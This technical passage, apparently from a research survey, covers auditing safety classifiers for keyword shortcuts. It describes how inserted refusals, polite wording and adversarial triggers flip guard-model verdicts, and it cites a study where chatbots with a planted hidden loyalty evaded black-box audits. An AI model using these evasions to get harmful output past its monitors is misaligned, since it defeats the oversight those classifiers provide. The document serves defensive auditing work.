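Repairing a classifier by lowering a word's influence can reduce false alarms but also make it miss more harmful texts. Suppose a classifier adds up word weights and labels a text unsafe when the total is above 0. A developer lowers the weight of "ignore", which appears in all four texts below, from 3 to 1.

| Text | Score from other words | Label at weight 3 | Label at weight 1 |
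|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question about a code warning | −2.0 | Unsafe (false alarm) | Safe |
| Harmless recipe | −3.5 | Safe | Safe |
| Openly worded attack | 0.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Attack inside a polite email | −1.5 | Unsafe | Safe (missed) |

An auditor who tested only the two harmless texts would see an improvement and no drawback. The polite attack gets through because the classifier had caught it only by the word "ignore".

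Tasawong and colleagues found this trade-off in WildGuard, using a correction that needs no retraining. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its keywords, and subtracted part of the score for the shuffled version:

corrected score = f(X) − α · λ · f(shuffled X).

f is the classifier's raw score, α sets the strength of the correction, and λ depends on the share of words in the prompt associated with one label. The correction was applied separately for harmful-associated and safe-associated words. The figures are percentages averaged over the six test sets.

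| Strength α | Recall, harmful words corrected | Precision | Recall, safe words corrected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.6 | 69.2 | 93.6 | 69.2 |
| 0.6 | 90.9 | 72.7 | 94.6 | 67.0 |
| 1.0 | 86.3 | 75.0 | 95.0 | 65.1 |

Correcting for harmful words made flags more reliable but let more harmful prompts through, and correcting for safe words did the reverse. The best F1 score was 80.8, compared with 79.6 without correction. Keywords often indicate the right label, so subtracting their effect also loses some correct answers. It also doesn't help the classifier recognise what the user wants. The shuffled prompt keeps words relevant to harm, so the correction removed some legitimate evidence. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that developers need to train classifiers to recognise intent and to depend less on keywords.

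InjecGuard shows the same pattern when the number of added harmless sentences changes. With 500 sentences, it flagged 25.4% of NotInject prompts and missed 19.5% of attacks. With 2,000, it flagged 7.4% and missed 28.9%. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the highest average accuracy, but the average for 2,000 was only 0.2 points lower. Operators could reasonably choose differently depending on whether they worry more about missing attacks or blocking customers.

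The trade-off isn't inevitable. The passages Dixon and colleagues added made false positive rates more even across identity terms without making false negative rates less even. Li and Liu's comparison of their own repair with an existing method for reducing shortcuts also shows that the effect on missed attacks depends on the method. The existing method raised NotInject accuracy to 86.7%, almost as high as theirs, but it increased missed attacks from 24.1% to 34.5%, while theirs reduced them to 22.6%. Testing on NotInject alone would not have revealed this difference.

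## Whether the shortcut recurs inside a model and across classifiers

An auditor who calls a shortcut "shared" may mean that the same parts of one classifier cause the error on many inputs, that several classifiers fail on the same cue, or that several training sets contain the same association. Each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The same internal components carry the effect on many inputs | Changing those components removes the effect on held-out inputs, and changing other components does not |
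| Several classifiers fail on the same cue | The cue flips more inputs than its controls do on each classifier |
| Several training sets contain the same association | Counts from each training set, and a check that the sets don't reuse each other's examples |

Two classifiers can fail on the same phrase, use the same internal components, or have the same association in their training data, and none of these implies the others. For example, they can fail on the same phrase through different internal components, and only one may rely on an association that both training sets contain.

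### Ablation and activation patching

Most current text classifiers are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token. Each layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads add information from other tokens, and MLP neurons add information computed from the token's own numbers. The last layer turns the final numbers into a label. Because the contributions are summed, a researcher can remove or replace one and see how the output changes.

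Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero. If an error then disappears, the component helped to cause it. But a component may never produce zero in normal use, so the change can disrupt the classifier in ways unrelated to the shortcut. Other components can also compensate for the missing one, which makes it look less important than it was.

Activation patching replaces a contribution with one from another input.

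1. Run the classifier on a text that contains the suspected shortcut, and record the score.
2. Run it on a matched text without the shortcut, and save the output of every component.
3. Run the first text again with one component's output replaced by the saved one.

Suppose a positive review scores −1.2 (negative) when it mentions a certain actor and 0.8 (positive) when it mentions someone else. If patching one attention head raises the first score to 0.3, that head accounts for 1.5 points of the 2.0-point difference, or 75%. The shares of several heads may not add up to 100%, because the heads affect one another. In a variant called path patching, the replaced output reaches only certain later components, so the researcher can tell whether a head affects the label directly or through other components.

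### Actor names as planted shortcuts

These methods are easier to judge on a model whose shortcut is already known. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify two-sentence extracts from film reviews. They planted one actor's name in a few positive training reviews and another's in a few negative ones. They then tested the model on about 10,000 reviews with the original name and with each planted name. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, when each planted name appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews.

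| | Original name | Name planted in positive reviews | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 84.1 | 96.8 | 54.3 |
| Negative reviews | 69.9 | 33.4 | 87.4 |

When the name pointed to the wrong label, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points on average. When the researchers planted the names in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier relied on them almost completely. It correctly classified only 1 to 7% of negative reviews that mentioned the actor planted in positive ones, depending on which of four pairs of actors the researchers used.

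At a frequency of 0.1%, or about 24 reviews, the same test lowered accuracy by 15 to 16 points for two of the pairs and by less than one point for the other two. For one of the affected pairs, accuracy was already 5.5 points lower at 0.01%, which is only two or three reviews, so part of its drop probably comes from something GPT-2 had already associated with that actor. Even when a fifth of the reviews with a planted name had the opposite label, the names still lowered accuracy by about 4 points at a frequency of 0.1%.

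Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching on 200 positive reviews to find the components involved, comparing the name planted in the negative reviews with random names of the same length and gender. A few attention heads in the last two of the twelve layers had the largest direct effect on the label, and the strongest of them attended more to the planted name than to random ones. These heads depended mostly on the first MLP layer. That layer seems to detect the name, and the late heads then carry its association with the label to the last token, where the classifier makes its decision.

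This path explains only part of the effect. When the researchers copied the activations along it from reviews with the planted name into reviews with a random name, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%. That is a little over half of the drop seen with the planted name itself, which lowered accuracy to 63.5%.

Ablating the late heads reduced the average accuracy drop from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than one point. But the repair worked much better for one name than the other. The name from the negative reviews now lowered accuracy on positive reviews by less than one point, while the name from the positive reviews still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11 points.

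The most important heads also differed between models trained with different names or frequencies, although every model started from the same GPT-2. When the planted name was rarer, the effect was spread over more components. So an auditor who finds a shortcut in one classifier can't assume it will be in the same place in another, even if both come from the same base model.

The heads can also help an auditor find cues. Eshuijs and colleagues score each token by multiplying the attention an influential head gives it by how strongly the token's information would favour one label. On ordinary reviews, this method picked out the rating "4/10" and a mention of the director Tarantino. The method needs one run per text, whereas LIME, a common alternative, needs at least a thousand. However, a full stop can score highly because it has collected information from the whole sentence, so the auditor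 still has to test a suspected cue by inserting or removing it.

### One attention head in toxicity classifiers

A classifier may need the same component that makes an attack work. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) attacked toxicity classifiers by replacing words, with different replacements for each text. They then ablated each attention head in turn by setting it to zero, which they call activation patching. For a RoBERTa classifier trained on Jigsaw, a collection of human-written comments, removing one head raised accuracy on the attacked texts by 70.4 points. When they chose the head using half of these texts, removing it worked equally well on the other half.

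Accuracy started near zero because it was measured only on texts where the attack had succeeded. The attack succeeded on 2,415 of 7,400 texts, and only 583 of the 7,400 were toxic. At least 1,832 of the 2,415, or 76%, must therefore have been harmless texts that the attack had pushed to "toxic". A classifier that labelled everything non-toxic would have scored at least 76% on these 2,415 texts, more than the 71% that removing the head achieved.

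In a follow-up that supports this reading, the researchers removed the two most vulnerable heads and varied the share of toxic texts in the test sets.

| Toxic share of the test set | Accuracy gained on attacked texts | Accuracy lost on ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 50% | 48.6 points | 19.5 points |
| 90% | 9.9 points | 36.9 points |

The heads evidently push the classifier towards "toxic", so removing them improves classification of harmless texts and worsens it for toxic ones. Furniturewala and Zubiaga reach the same conclusion and call them toxic-class detectors. They report a small drop of at most 0.6 points, on a test set with 7.9% toxic texts. On a balanced set, removing the one head lowered performance by 11.6 points. An operator who mainly worries about missed harm would probably do better to keep that head.

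On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, removing one head restored only about 24 points of accuracy for either base model. Retraining on attacked examples worked better, with RoBERTa reaching 58.9% accuracy on attacked texts, compared with 29.8% after removing two heads. But RoBERTa and BERT each had one head that was the most vulnerable on both datasets. This suggests that the base model can influence where a weakness sits, in contrast to the GPT-2 results. Removing one head from Llama Guard 2 raised accuracy on attacked texts from 3.3% to 40.6%, but the study did not measure how this affected accuracy on ordinary texts.

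### Masking the components behind the refusal shortcut

Feng and colleagues looked for components that carry the refusal shortcut and that the classifier can otherwise do without. They gave every attention head and MLP neuron a switch that assigns it either to a version of the classifier they would keep or to one they would discard. Training leaves the classifier's weights alone and adjusts only the switches, to minimise

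L = 10 · L_correct(kept) + L_shortcut(discarded) + 10 · L_size.

The first term is small when the kept version reproduces the classifier's normal outputs. The second is small when the discarded version reproduces the classifier's mistakes on harmful responses with a refusal inserted. The third penalises discarding many components.

The researchers fitted a separate mask for each of seven classifiers, leaving out the two Nemotron models, which had hardly reacted to refusals. For most classifiers, they used 300 combinations of a harmful response and a refusal that had fooled the classifier, and 150 ordinary responses. After fitting each mask, they permanently set the discarded components to zero.

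The next table shows the results for refusals at the start of the 282 harmful responses in WildGuard's test set. The false alarms are counts out of 1,406 unharmful responses and follow from the published recall and F1 scores.

| Classifier | Components removed | Flipped by a refusal, before | After | False alarms, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 8.6% | 37.7% | 2.9% | 29 | 47 |
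| GuardReasoner 1B | 2.7% | 21.7% | 11.7% | 42 | 70 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 4.3% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 42 | 44 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1.6% | 18.1% | 0.4% | 79 | 168 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.9% | 6.4% | 0.4% | 37 | 90 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.9% | 8.9% | 0.4% | 68 | 75 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 69 | 72 |

The average failure rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. It also fell for refusals in the middle of a response (from 7.66% to 2.28%) and at the end (from 12.17% to 2.82%), although the researchers had fitted the masks only on refusals at the start. On the Aegis2 test set, the rate for refusals at the start fell from 20.35% to 4.14%. These results suggest that, within one classifier, some of the same components contribute to the effect at different positions and on different sets of responses. They don't show whether two classifiers use similar components, because each classifier has its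 own mask.

The researchers fitted and tested the masks on the same three refusal sentences, and they report no results for new wordings after masking. It is therefore unclear whether the masks removed a general reaction to refusals or only a reaction to these sentences.

For the Llama Guard models, part of the improvement may also come from a greater tendency to label any response "harmful". Their false alarms more than doubled, and a classifier with this tendency will be harder to flip to "unharmful" with any insertion. One could test this by lowering the original classifier's threshold for "harmful" until it raises as many false alarms as the masked one, then inserting the refusals again.

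This explanation doesn't fit Qwen3Guard. The smaller model's false alarms barely rose and it caught slightly fewer harmful responses, yet refusals almost stopped flipping its verdicts. But its flip rate fell below the 5.0% that neutral sentences had caused before masking, so the mask may have made the model less sensitive to any inserted text. Rerunning the neutral sentences after masking would test this. Feng and colleagues also don't report the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen components.

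Breaking the classifier can also lower its failure rate, because a refusal can't flip the verdict on a harmful response that the classifier already misses. When the researchers masked only neurons in WildGuard, refusals flipped no verdicts, but the share of harmful responses it caught when no refusal was present fell from 67% to 30%. Masking only attention heads left accuracy intact but reduced the failure rate only to 16.0%.

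The masks did little damage to the classifiers' ability to recognise real refusals. On the five classifiers that label refusals, F1 on this task changed by at most 2.1 points, while the share of harmful responses they mistook for refusals because of an inserted refusal fell from 25.3% to 7.7%. Recognising real refusals and being misled by inserted ones are therefore at least partly separable inside these models.

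### Leaving out one training set at a time

Counting labels, as Feng and colleagues did for refusals, works when the auditor already suspects a feature. An auditor can also check whether a classifier's success depends on having seen a particular dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts, including requests for harmful content and prompt injections, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. A probe is a small classifier that receives a language model's internal activations instead of the text.

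Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe can do well on them by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. For example, if all the emails in the training data come from one harmless dataset, the probe can learn to label anything that looks like an email as harmless. A random split puts emails from that dataset in both the training and the test data, so a probe that relies on this rule would still do well on the test.

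Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every dataset. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training, a drop of 8.4 points. A random malicious prompt therefore scored below a random harmless one 0.4% of the time in the first test and 8.8% in the second. The drop was 8.0 to 16.5 points for three other language models. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 82.6% on a collection of emails, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on one of the prompt-injection datasets.

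The gap shows that the usual test overstates how well the probes generalise, but shortcuts may not explain the whole gap. The removed dataset may contain a type of attack that is missing from the others. The overall AUROC also compares scores from separately trained probes, whose scales may differ.

Fomin therefore also looked at individual features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. These features are often easier to interpret than single neurons. Let w_j be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. The coefficient retention is

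r_j = min_i [ w_j^(−i) / w_j ].

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the datasets, 1.9 without dataset A, 1.8 without B and 0.3 without C. Its retention is 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15, so most of its weight depends on C. A negative retention means the feature points to the opposite label when one dataset is missing.

Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had a retention of 0.5 or less. The share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Six of the 14 features were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so an auditor who compared only these rates would have taken the six for good evidence of malice.

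Fomin does not claim that the 14 features cause the gap. Removing all of them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry much of the same information. This redundancy is also a reason for caution about the measure, because leaving out a dataset can move weight between two nearly interchangeable features without changing what the probe relies on.

Fomin also tried a broader intervention, removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets. Average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. The effect ranged from a gain of 21 points on one dataset to a loss of 34 on another. Information about a prompt's source thus seems to overlap with information about whether it is malicious, so deleting the first damages the second. Six other standard methods didn't close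 the gap either.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing is a poor way to find an association that several datasets share. If a phrase marks malicious prompts in three datasets and one is left out, the probe can still learn the phrase from the other two. The feature's retention stays near 1, and the probe does well on the left-out dataset because the phrase predicts the label there too. To find such a shortcut, an auditor has to count the phrase in each dataset and then test benign texts that contain it.

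### Probes that learn the form of a request

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) built such texts in *False Sense of Security* for probes that detect malicious prompts. The probes scored at least 98% when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but did far worse on new collections of harmful prompts. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5% to 29.0% on one collection and 41.7% on another.

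To test what the probes had learned, GPT-4o was used to replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly labelled only 8 to 37% of these prompts harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts from two of the collections, the probes labelled 83 to 100% of them correctly. The probes also wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain dangerous-sounding words.

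This is good evidence that the probes react to the form of a request. It would have been useful to rephrase the original harmful prompts in the same way, since probes that rely on form should then miss many of them. Without this test, it is hard to tell whether rephrasing removes the feature the probes had learned or makes any text look more like the harmless training data.

Wang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases scored 84 to 100% on prompts from the training datasets. The datasets are therefore easy to separate by vocabulary, but two classifiers can reach similar scores in different ways. When asked directly whether prompts were harmful, three of the language models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The models could evidently distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, so the weakness lies in what the probes learned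 from the activations.

### Triggers that transfer between classifiers

A trigger transfers if it was found on one classifier and also works on another. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested this on sentiment classifiers with different architectures and pre-trained embeddings. The embeddings stayed fixed during training. GloVe and FastText embeddings give a word the same vector in every sentence, while BERT's vector for a word depends on the context.

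The table reports the success rate of a transferred trigger divided by that of a trigger found on the target classifier itself, so 1 means that the two worked equally well. Each range covers the target architectures, excluding the classifier on which the transferred trigger was found.

| Trigger found on | Reviews | FastText targets | GloVe targets | BERT targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | Yelp | 0.42–0.80 | 0–0.20 | 0–0.44 |
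| FastText | Films | 0.93–1.00 | 0.70–1.00 | 0.02–0.12 |
| GloVe | Yelp | 0–0.31 | 0.31–0.73 | 0–0.43 |
| GloVe | Films | 0.82–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.02–0.12 |
| BERT | Yelp | 0.02–0.10 | 0.15–0.37 | 0.67–0.70 |
| BERT | Films | 0–0.10 | 0–0.01 | 1.16–1.56 |

On Yelp reviews, triggers mostly transferred best between classifiers with the same embeddings. On film reviews, they transferred almost equally well between GloVe and FastText classifiers. All the film classifiers were trained on the same reviews, so either the shared training data or some similarity between the two sets of embeddings could explain this result. The BERT classifiers split text into pieces of words, while the others used whole words, so the difference in tokenizers may have contributed to the poor transfer between BERT and the other classifiers.

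The ratios can make a weak effect look strong. In the first row, 0.44 means that the trigger flipped 6% of the target's inputs, while a trigger found on that target flipped 14%. To judge how dangerous a trigger is, an auditor needs the flip rate itself, which is 6% here.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a newer example, in which several general language models used to judge answers accepted ones with no content as correct, such as a lone punctuation mark or a stock phrase announcing that a solution will follow. An empty answer can't be right, so these verdicts were clearly wrong. But these judges assess correctness, not safety, and finding the same failure in models from different developers doesn't identify its source. The developers may have trained their models on similar web text or on examples written by one another's models.

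### What transfer says about the cause

If a trigger found on one guard model also works on a second, the two models may have learned the same association from overlapping training data or inherited it from a common base model, or they may share a tokenizer that splits the trigger into the same unusual pieces. The second model may also be fragile, in which case random words in the same place would flip its labels too.

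An auditor who can train classifiers could test whether a shortcut comes from the data or the base model by training two base models, A and B, on each of two datasets, 1 and 2. She then searches for a trigger on A1, the classifier made by training A on dataset 1. If the trigger also works on B1 but not on A2, the data are the more likely cause. If it works on A2 but not on B1, the base model is more likely. A and B should use the same tokenizer, since otherwise the trigger may fail on B1 only because B splits it differently.

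Existing guard models rarely allow such a clean comparison. WildGuard and the GuardReasoner models share the refusal shortcut and much of their training data but not a base model, which suggests that the shortcut comes from the data.

When a trigger fails to transfer, the second classifier may still have a shortcut of its own. Furniturewala and Zubiaga took texts that had fooled their BERT and RoBERTa classifiers and tried them on Llama Guard 2, a larger model. The attacks changed a correct label to a wrong one for only 2 to 15% of these texts, depending on the source classifier. But when the researchers attacked Llama Guard 2 directly, they succeeded on 80% of 2,000 texts.

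The actor names show the same problem with a known shortcut. Each of the GPT-2 classifiers trained with names in 1% of the reviews relied heavily on its own pair of actors. An auditor who found the pair for one classifier and tried it on another would probably see little effect, because the second classifier had learned different names. She would have to search the second classifier separately to discover that it used the same kind of shortcut.

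## What an audit can and cannot establish

An audit that confirms a collapse shows that a weakness exists under test conditions, but not how often it causes errors in ordinary use, because the auditor inserted the cue. The apologetic refusal that Feng and colleagues inserted flipped WildGuard's verdict on 37.7% of harmful responses. If 20 of every 10,000 harmful responses on some service opened with such a refusal, the refusal would cause WildGuard to miss about 8 of them. If users learned to make the chatbot open this way and 2,000 of every 10,000 did, it would cause about 750 misses. Both estimates assume that a refusal the chatbot writes itself has the same effect as an inserted one.

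To replace the invented 20 with a measured number, the operator has to sample traffic that contains the cue and have people label it. The sample must include texts that the classifier passed as safe, because any harmful texts it missed are among them.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose an auditor inserts one trigger into 300 held-out inputs that the classifier had correctly flagged, and no label flips. If the true flip rate is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

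q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) audits detectors that check text against written rules and reports limits of this kind instead of perfect scores.

The limit applies to that trigger, on inputs like those 300. If the auditor tries 1,000 triggers and none flips a prediction, a limit that holds for all 1,000 at once is about 3.2%. That limit still doesn't cover untried triggers, and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token triggers.

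*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) gives an example of what a search can miss. The researchers trained chatbots to serve a particular principal's interests under certain conditions. When auditors didn't know who the principal was, five auditing techniques detected this behaviour in 0% of cases, even if the auditors knew the condition that activated it. Each technique got 30 completions per model, so by the same formula each zero is compatible with a rate of up to 9.5%. But the techniques probably failed more because the auditors didn't know the principal than because the samples were small. Similarly, an auditor who never thinks of refusals can test thousands of other phrases on WildGuard without finding its best-known weakness.

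An audit that uses only label-preserving changes also can't detect excessive invariance. Sadhu and colleagues tested for it by pairing each rule with each scenario. One rule lets a bank apply simplified checks to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000, and the other swaps the two limits. One scenario describes a retail account and the other an institutional account, each holding $2,500. Each rule allows simplified checks in only one scenario, and each scenario qualifies under only one rule, so a detector has to use both to do better than chance.

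Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard never receive the rule, so their AUROC of 0.50 to 0.52 is unsurprising. Latent Policy Guard receives it but scored 0.535. It usually cited the relevant rule's position correctly, but replacing that rule with one that permitted the conduct changed only 7.1% of its "unsafe" verdicts. A language model that reasoned step by step reached 0.849 on a subset of the same cases, so the task is solvable.

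### How access changes the search

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. For a safety classifier, these kinds of access allow roughly the following.

| What the auditor gets | Their term | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Black-box | Testing readable cues, trying triggers found on other models, searching by counting flips |
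| Scores as well | Grey-box | Searching by loss, measuring shifts that don't change the label |
| Weights as well | White-box | Gradient-guided search, ablation, activation patching, fine-tuning |
| Training data and documentation | Outside-the-box | Counting associations, checking whether test inputs were in the training data |

Access to the training data is separate from access to the weights. An auditor who has only the weights can run the strongest searches but cannot count how often refusals in the training data are labeled harmless.

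Searching for a trigger is much harder with only labels. For example, a classifier might label inputs unsafe when their unsafe score is above 0 in log-odds. If the inputs score 3 and each copy of a word lowers the score by 2, adding one copy changes no labels, but adding two changes them all. A program that builds its trigger one word at a time would keep the first copy if it had scores, but labels alone would give it no reason to. Having weights as well as scores may help less than having scores as well as labels. In Arockiaraj and colleagues' sentiment experiment, random candidates selected by loss did almost as well on positive reviews as candidates found with gradients.

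Casper and colleagues also point out that black-box access can prevent an auditor from testing an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. If a chatbot with a guard declines a request, the auditor may not know whether the model or the guard blocked it. Legal barriers can also limit an audit. Young left commercial moderation services out of his comparison because their terms restrict adversarial testing.

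Later work is less critical of black-box audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and argues that its results reflect how the system would behave in practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also treats it as a minimum, but expects higher levels of assurance to require more access, such as scores, weights or permission to fine-tune. *AuditBench* (2026) provides stronger evidence against the earlier criticism. On language models with planted hidden behaviours, the most successful auditing tools were black-box tools with added scaffolding. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made little difference on another.

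I don't think this result carries over well to safety classifiers. An auditor can question a language model, and its answers may reveal a bias. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), black-box audits succeeded more often on planted biases that the model openly used in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). A classifier that returns one word provides no such evidence, so an auditor has to rely more on its scores and weights.

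White-box access can also make a report look better supported than it is. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) studied audit reports written with a language model's help and found that supplying internal evidence changed what the reports cited. Because citing evidence doesn't make it valid, the study included a control that paired each case with internal evidence from the wrong case. Someone auditing a classifier could similarly swap evidence about attention heads or features between cases and check whether readers find the mismatched evidence just as convincing.

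### Thresholds, formats and updates

The same classifier can pass or fail an audit depending on its decision threshold. On the regulatory cases that Sadhu and colleagues used, guard models at their shipped thresholds caught only 8 to 22% of violations. Resetting the threshold with ten labelled pairs raised the F1 score from 0.16 to 0.80 for Qwen3Guard and from 0.12 to 0.72 for WildGuard. These guards were built for other kinds of harm, but the threshold matters in any audit because it determines how many inputs can be tested for flips. If a classifier catches 15% of 300 harmful inputs, only those 45 can flip to safe. Zero flips among 45 inputs gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 6.4% on the flip rate, compared with 1% for zero flips among all 300.

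A guard's AUROC also depends on whether the text goes into the slot for the user's prompt or the slot for the chatbot's response. WildGuard's AUROC on the regulatory cases was 0.785 in the prompt slot and 0.875 in the response slot. An earlier draft of the study used the weaker slot for three guards and understated their AUROC by 0.02 to 0.09.

The order of the text can matter even more. Sadhu and colleagues' own detector reads the language model's activations at the last token. Its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.668 when the text ended with the rule instead of the case. A cue added at the end could therefore disrupt such a detector regardless of what the cue means.

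Guard models that generate their verdict need a prompt template that tells them what to do. Young ran five of them with seven templates each. Accuracy varied by 1.0 percentage point for the larger Qwen3Guard but by 20.7 points for the smaller ShieldGemma. Young's program couldn't read a verdict in 13 to 21% of the answers from one of NVIDIA's Nemotron guards. If the surrounding software lets a text through when the answer is unreadable, a cue that produces unreadable answers is as harmful as one that produces "safe", so the auditor has to state how she counted them. Young also sampled the answers with some randomness and ran each prompt once. An auditor who does this should run the unchanged inputs twice, because some labels may flip between runs.

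Some classifiers take a language model's embeddings as input, so updating the language model can invalidate an audit even if the classifier itself doesn't change. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulated such an update by adding noise to the embeddings while keeping a toxicity classifier fixed. The AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, which is chance. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors, so an operator who monitored confidence alone could miss the failure.

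Sahoo and colleagues describe a noise level of 0.02 as a rotation of about 1 degree, which fits the version in which they shift every embedding in one fixed direction. But when they add independent noise to each of 896 dimensions, the noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding, so the angle is about 31 degrees. They also caution that real updates may change embeddings differently, and they list the size of real drift as unknown. The study is a good reason to repeat an audit after an update, but it doesn't show how often updates break a classifier.

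A chatbot update can affect a standalone guard such as WildGuard, even though the guard doesn't read the chatbot's embeddings. This can happen if the new chatbot phrases its answers differently, for example by refusing in words that were rare in the guard's training data.

### Unreadable triggers and natural cues

If a search returns a string that no ordinary user would type, anyone who can run the search or copy its result can fool the classifier. The string is weaker evidence about ordinary inputs, since it may be so unlike the training examples that the classifier's output is close to arbitrary. An operator can also block some such strings by filtering out text to which a language model assigns very low probability.

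Natural cues are more relevant to ordinary users, who may write them by accident, but a list of these cues can miss features nobody thought of. *On Guardrail Models Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that most of the 15 guard models tested were vulnerable to both simple input changes and adversarial attacks.

A sensible audit uses both nonsense strings and natural phrases and reports their results separately, because averaging a 90% flip rate for a nonsense string with a 5% rate for a polite phrase gives a figure that describes neither. An unreadable trigger can also help the auditor find a readable cue. The auditor can remove the trigger's tokens one at a time, look up the ones that affect the flip rate in the training data, and write natural sentences that contain them. If these sentences also flip labels, the weakness affects natural text too.

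### Checking the audit on planted shortcuts

Finding no shortcuts is more informative if the same audit finds shortcuts that are known to exist. An auditor can check this by planting shortcuts in copies of a classifier and running the full search on those copies.

Several studies offer designs for planting shortcuts. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) plants single tokens, combinations of tokens, and tokens whose order matters. *DISCO* (2024) varies how many training texts contain the planted pattern and how strongly the pattern correlates with a label, and leaves the test set clean. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) plants the word "honestly", a set of 15 phrases with a similar meaning, or any word from a category. Eshuijs and colleagues object that earlier tests planted only extreme shortcuts, which is why the range matters.

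The copies of a safety classifier should be trained from the same base model as the original and on similar data. A colleague should plant the shortcuts, leave some copies without any, and hide the list of planted shortcuts from the auditor. The auditor then uses the same methods and number of queries as in the real audit. The colleague also needs to insert each planted phrase into test inputs to confirm that the classifier learned it, because a shortcut it never learned shouldn't count as a miss.

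In the invented results below, the auditor also reported a shortcut in 1 of 20 clean copies. The last column assumes that half of all classifiers have the kind of shortcut in question.

| Planted shortcut | Found | Chance that a classifier has such a shortcut after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| One word, strong effect | 19 of 20 | 5% |
| One word, weak effect | 11 of 20 | 32% |
| A set of 15 synonyms | 2 of 20 | 49% |

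For the weak word, a clean audit lowers the chance that a copy has the planted shortcut from 50% to 32%. The calculation is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.95) = 0.32, where 0.45 is the share of planted copies that pass the audit and 0.95 is the share of clean copies that pass. A clean audit is good evidence against a strong one-word shortcut but almost no evidence against a shortcut based on a set of synonyms, for which the chance fell only from 50% to 49%.

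Planted shortcuts may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. In *How to train your model organism*, success on the test cases correlated with a property of the trained models unrelated to the auditor's skill. Testing an audit on planted shortcuts therefore estimates its sensitivity only to shortcuts like those.

### What a formal certificate covers

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many points, which no search can do. Kezins and colleagues wrote such proofs for three toxicity classifiers they had trained. The proofs concern only each classifier's last layer, which computes σ(w · h + b) from the list of numbers h that represents the text.

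Each classifier processed 10,000 harmful texts, and the box encloses the resulting lists of numbers h. The lowest score in the box comes from taking the lower bound of each number with a positive weight and the upper bound of each number with a negative weight. With weights (2, −1), b = 0 and a box from 1 to 3 in one direction and 0 to 1 in the other, the lowest value before applying σ is 2 · 1 − 1 · 1 = 1, and σ(1) is 0.73. Since this is above the threshold of 0.5, the whole box is certified. If the box started at 0.2 instead of 1 in the first direction, the lowest score would be 0.35, and the proof would fail.

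Every box failed certification for all three classifiers. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a box that contains a missed text can't be certified, and several of the harmful texts used to draw the boxes already had scores of 0.002 to 0.070.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the same lists of numbers and calculated how much of each lies above a threshold that balances the two kinds of error, and above a lower one that catches every harmful text in the test set. The false alarms below are calculated from the published precision and recall on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts.

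| Classifier | Coverage, balanced threshold | Harmful texts caught | Coverage, lower threshold | False alarms, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 86 of 100 | 100% | 59 of 100 |
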